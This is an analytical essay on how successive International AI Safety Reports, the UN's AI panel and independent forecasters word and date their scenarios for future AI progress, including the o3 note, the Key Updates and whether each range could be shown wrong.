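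The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects a related but narrower milestone much sooner. Its model estimates when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on an earlier version of these estimates, reports that in January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 and Eli Lifland's was early 2032. Although the two worked closely together, Kokotajlo therefore thought an automated coder was more likely than not to arrive by the end of 2030, and Lifland did not.

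These dates and the panel's are about two decades apart. Part of the gap comes from different definitions, since AI could take over programming long before it outperformed most lawyers and psychologists. The rest probably reflects a real disagreement about how quickly progress in software spreads to other work and feeds back into AI research.

The forecast dates also change. FutureSearch reports that both medians drifted later during 2025. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier again in a major update, after concluding that METR's time horizon was doubling every four months. In August, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them slightly earlier still. If the Safety Report had adopted the group's estimates in December 2025, those estimates would have been out of date two months after publication.

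This instability and the gap between the forecasts are a good reason for the Safety Report not to adopt one set of probabilities as its own, but a weaker reason to leave the forecasts out. A short table of outside estimates, with the exact question and date for each, would have shown readers how much forecasters disagree. It would also have given them a better starting point than assuming a 25% chance for each scenario. The Key Updates could have kept the table current.

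### The UN panel's single sequence

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) instead describes a single sequence of developments, although Bengio co-chairs the panel that wrote it. In the short term, larger models appear and early AI agents handle real-world tasks. In the medium term, networks of agents appear, AI can reason about cause and effect, and it becomes more closely integrated with robots. In the long term, agents improve themselves and the technology accelerates exponentially.

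The sequence has neither probabilities nor dates, so a reader can't tell whether to expect self-improving agents in 2030 or 2060. The heading calls these trajectories "possible", but the panel's main takeaway is that the field is advancing rapidly towards agent networks and, ultimately, self-improving systems, which sounds like a forecast. The panel also writes that improvement has not slowed and may be accelerating. It mentions shortages of energy and good data as obstacles to steady progress, but doesn't describe a future in which those shortages prevent it.

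A single undated path is less useful for planning than the OECD's four scenarios. Those scenarios are unweighted, but a reader can at least see that they include a plateau as a possibility. With only one path to read, someone may give it a probability close to 100% without noticing.

The United Nations panel is more careful in its chapter on economics, where it cites a survey that asked for forecasts both overall and under a scenario of rapid AI progress. The median economist expected total factor productivity, a measure of how efficiently an economy uses labour and capital, to grow 1.2% a year in the United States up to 2030. Under rapid progress, the figure rose to between 1.9% and 2.0%. Most of the disagreement was between experts who assumed the same AI progress but expected different economic results. More accurate probabilities for the four scenarios would therefore remove only a small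 part of a finance ministry's uncertainty about growth.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can still change its approach to AI progress. According to the web page for its *Preliminary Report*, the panel's next annual report will inform a UN dialogue on AI governance in New York in May 2027.

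## How the range was reworded from 2024 to 2026

The 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions all give a wide range for future AI progress. The 2024 edition presented the range as what experts believed, while the 2026 edition presents it as a set of scenarios with an end date.

| | 2024 interim report | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths | Slow, rapid, extremely rapid | Slow, rapid, extremely rapid | Stalls, slows, continues, accelerates |
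| Period | "Coming years", including the near future | "Coming months and years" | Up to 2030 |
| Includes a plateau? | No | No | Yes |
| Basis | Disagreement among experts | Expert opinion and available evidence | Scenarios that the OECD constructed |
| Says what AI systems could do on each path? | No | No | Yes |

### Expert opinion, evidence and plausibility

In the 2024 interim report, Bengio writes that experts "variously support" the possibility of slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress. The highlights at the front state more bluntly that some experts think a slowdown is "by far most likely", while others think extremely rapid progress is possible or likely. The later editions don't state as plainly that some experts strongly favour one end of the range.

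A claim like this is easy to check, because it is true as long as some experts hold each view. It also provides little information about the future, since the range includes a path whether three experts support it or three hundred. Bengio acknowledges that the range is wide because there is no agreed method for predicting the pace of progress.

The experts disagreed mainly about whether developers could get much further by scaling up and refining existing techniques. Optimists pointed to the steady gains from more compute and data. Sceptics answered that current systems lacked causal reasoning, common sense and a flexible model of the world, which would require new research breakthroughs. The interim report adds that the two views may be compatible, since AI systems can reason worse than most people and still improve with each generation.

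The 2025 report kept the three labels but made a stronger claim. Bengio writes that "both expert opinions and available evidence support each of these trajectories". The evidence in that edition is uneven, with rapid progress the best supported. The top score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, rose from around 5% in 2021 to 94.8% in 2024, and growth in training compute looked feasible until about 2030. For slow progress, the report cites studies in which irrelevant sentences made models much worse at simple word problems. The performance of a preview version of OpenAI's o1 dropped by 17.5%.

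The case for extremely rapid progress was weaker. Inference scaling looked promising, and developers were already using AI to write software and design chips, but Bengio notes that the effect of this on the pace of progress had "received little study". Statistical models of past benchmark gains suggested that sudden large jumps were unlikely but couldn't rule them out. "Support" for the fastest path therefore seems to mean little more than that nobody had ruled it out.

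The 2026 report uses a weaker word, "plausible", for a more detailed set of outcomes. In the executive summary, Bengio and colleagues say that progress could "slow or plateau", continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically, which reads like three paths. Only the section on 2030 treats a slowdown and a plateau as separate paths.

The labels also changed from describing speed ("slow", "rapid") to comparing future speed with recent speed ("slows", "continues", "accelerates"). If AI progress had become extremely rapid by early 2026, the "continues" scenario would describe what the 2025 report called extremely rapid progress. A reader therefore can't tell from the labels alone whether expectations rose or fell between the two editions.

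### The Chair's note on o3

OpenAI announced its o3 results in December 2024, after the main text of the 2025 report was finished. Bengio responded with a two-page note at the front of the report.

o3 outperformed earlier models and, on some of the tests, many human experts. A chart compares its scores with those of earlier models on benchmarks that include a mathematics competition, a set of real software problems, FrontierMath, and ARC-AGI, the abstract reasoning test behind the breakthrough that Bengio described.

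He cautioned that OpenAI had not yet released o3 and that there was no public information about how well it worked outside tests, especially on open-ended tasks. Some recent models in the chart, including o3, had also benefited from extra software around the model and more compute per question, so the chart does not compare the models alone.

Bengio takes the results as evidence that the pace of progress may stay high or even accelerate. He thinks they also suggest that inference scaling may overcome some earlier limitations. This scaling makes models more expensive to use, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had just shown with its model R1 that researchers were bringing the cost down. In his view, the results also make it more urgent to understand how much AI developers' own use of AI speeds up their work.

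In the rest of the note, Bengio wrote that better science and programming skills had already added to the evidence for cyber and biological risks. He said o3 could also matter for jobs, energy use and loss of control, although the same abilities could help people defend against misuse. He asked readers of the report's risk assessments to remember that AI had become more capable since the experts wrote them. He had no information to confirm or rule out major new risks, and called for research on the question within "weeks and months".

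In the key findings, progress could still be "anything from slow to extremely rapid", now with a footnote pointing to the note. The o3 results made the slow path less likely but did not contradict this range. Because the range had no probabilities, the only way to reflect the change in it would have been to drop a path.

An example shows what the wording leaves out. Suppose a reader thought all three paths equally likely before the announcement. Suppose also that results as strong as o3's had a 10% chance of appearing if progress was slow, 30% if it was rapid and 40% if it was extremely rapid. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) After seeing the results, the reader should give slow progress a probability of

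$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.3 + 0.4} = 12.5\%$$

The slow path has fallen to less than half of its original 33%, yet a reader would still describe the range as slow to extremely rapid. Policymakers can learn that the balance had shifted only from the note, which is more personal than the rest of the report. Bengio writes it partly in the first person, whereas the disclaimer says the report does not represent its Chair's views.

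### Why the team began issuing Key Updates

The o3 announcement made the 2025 report out of date on an important point before it was published. In the foreword to the First Key Update, Bengio writes that AI is moving too quickly for one publication a year, because significant changes can happen within months and sometimes weeks. He gives this as the reason for the Key Updates, which are meant to be shorter reports on the most important developments between full editions.

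The First Key Update mainly changed the explanation for progress. The 2025 report had attributed it mainly to larger pre-training runs and refined algorithms, while the update attributed much of it to post-training and inference scaling.

It also reported that the best models answered about 26% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from more than 100 subjects, up from less than 5% for models from early 2024. Several models had reached gold-medal level on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Multiple developers had added safeguards to their newest models as a precaution against people misusing the models' knowledge of biological, chemical and other weapons.

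The update's five highlights cover recent capabilities, safeguards, the labour market and the behaviour of models under evaluation. None of them restates or revises the range. The update offered new evidence in October 2025 about how fast AI might advance, but the official wording of the range was still the one from January.

The updates shorten the delay but do not remove it, since the newest scores in the first update were about two months old when it was published.

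### What the 2026 wording gained and lost

In his foreword to the 2026 report, Bengio says that the team used new research from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to present "more specific scenarios and forecasts" and help policymakers understand the range of possible outcomes despite the uncertainty. He lists this among several changes meant to make the report more useful and accessible.

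The scenarios in the 2026 edition are more specific. A labour ministry can't do much with the phrase "extremely rapid", because it could mean better chatbots or the automation of most office work. The 2024 and 2025 editions both discuss whether scaling could produce AI that performs at a broadly human level on most cognitive tasks, but they don't assign that outcome to any of their three paths. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues say which scenario has AI systems as useful assistants in 2030 and which has them as the equals of human remote workers, so the ministry can ask how many of its programmes would still make sense in each case.

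The 2025 report's phrase "the coming months and years" also has no end date, so very fast progress in 2029 could still prove the report right after four slow years. A scenario for 2030 can be checked against the world in 2030. Each scenario also comes with its own causes, which officials can watch for in the meantime. Falling investment, for example, would point towards a stall or a slowdown.

Rapid progress through 2025 doesn't rule out the newly added plateau, because the stall in that scenario begins later. Five years also leave more time than a few months for money, data or ideas to run short. The earlier editions discussed such bottlenecks at length, but the plateau's place in the range was new.

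The main information lost in the rewording is who believes what. The interim report said that some experts were confident of a slowdown and roughly why. In the 2026 section, Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree and summarise their reasons, but they omit the sceptics' argument about causal reasoning and common sense. What remains of that argument is mostly the "slows" scenario's list of AI weaknesses, such as poor continual learning. This makes it harder for a policymaker to judge whether the sceptics' original objections have held up.

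A summary can also easily reduce the four scenarios to one. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview published on the day of the launch, introduces the 2026 report as one that "describes accelerating capabilities". Acceleration is only one of the four scenarios for the years ahead, though the phrase may fairly describe the preceding year. A range like "slow to extremely rapid" is short enough to quote in full in a headline.

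### Was 2025 consistent with the earlier range?

In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues conclude that developments were "largely" consistent with the "rapid AI progress trajectories" outlined in the previous edition. They cite more capable, cheaper and more widely used systems, better agents, the spread of inference scaling, large data centre investments and the routine use of AI tools in AI development.

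Only some of this is evidence of rapid progress in capabilities. Prices can fall and more people can use AI even if the best systems hardly improve. Data centre announcements show what companies expect, which may be wrong. The better agents and the gains in scientific reasoning are more relevant, but the 2025 report never said how much improvement would count as rapid. The plural "trajectories" also seems to cover both rapid and extremely rapid progress, so the statement rules out only slow progress.

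Some of the evidence would also have supported a sceptical view, though it is compatible with the word "largely". The First Key Update cites findings that reasoning models' performance fell by as much as 65% when researchers rephrased benchmark questions. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark designed to limit the effect of memorised answers, the top reasoning model solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones without outside tools. Both the 2025 and 2026 reports list sensitivity to irrelevant information among the weaknesses of current systems.

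The apparent pace of progress also depends on the measure used. Bengio reports that the top system's score on a high-quality subset of SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 22% to 45% between April and August 2024. Bengio later gives about 40% for late 2024 and more than 60% for mid-2025. The two sets of figures probably come from different test set-ups, since the best score should not have fallen from 45% to about 40%. Taken at face value, the figures show a gain of 23 percentage points in four months, then only about 15 to 20 in most of a year. This could mean that progress slowed or that the remaining problems were harder.

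Time horizons give a clearer result. According to Infostart's *Egyre több a megtévesztő magatartású AI, miközben küszöbön a nagy ugrás* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the UN panel that Bengio co-chairs found that the complexity of the tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months. Suppose the 2025 report had defined "rapid" as a doubling of the 50% time horizon at that pace. The First Key Update gives a starting point of 18 minutes, and the table shows what each path would then have meant after a year. (The definitions and calculations come from neither the panel nor the Safety Report.)

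| Path | Doubling time | 50% horizon after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | More than 7 months | Less than 59 minutes |
| Rapid | 4 to 7 months | 59 to 144 minutes |
| Extremely rapid | Less than 4 months | More than 144 minutes |

The actual figure was "over 2 hours", and the OECD used 137 minutes as its starting point for late 2025. By this definition, progress was rapid and only seven minutes short of extremely rapid. The test isn't fair, because the panel chose its range after the fact and the year began before the 2025 report came out. But it does show that adding one number would have made the 2025 wording falsifiable. A horizon of 40 minutes or four hours, for example, would have clearly missed the "rapid" path.

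It is hard to find a result that would have been inconsistent with the full range, from slow to extremely rapid. The range had no upper limit. A complete standstill might have fallen below it, if "slow" means at least some progress. The 2026 report added a plateau, so a standstill would now fit, and only a decline in what AI systems can do would fall outside the range.

A wide range can still be honest and useful. In January 2025, a minister who was certain that AI had peaked, or that human-level systems were a year away, could learn from the report that the evidence didn't justify such confidence. But a range wide enough to do this shouldn't be credited as a correct prediction when later events fall inside it. The Chair's note made a riskier suggestion, that inference scaling might overcome earlier limitations. It has a stronger claim to have been right, since the technique spread across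 the industry within a year.

The 2026 report gives dates and numbers for its software trend and its mathematics forecasts, so later results could clearly contradict them. This will make them easier to check in a third edition.
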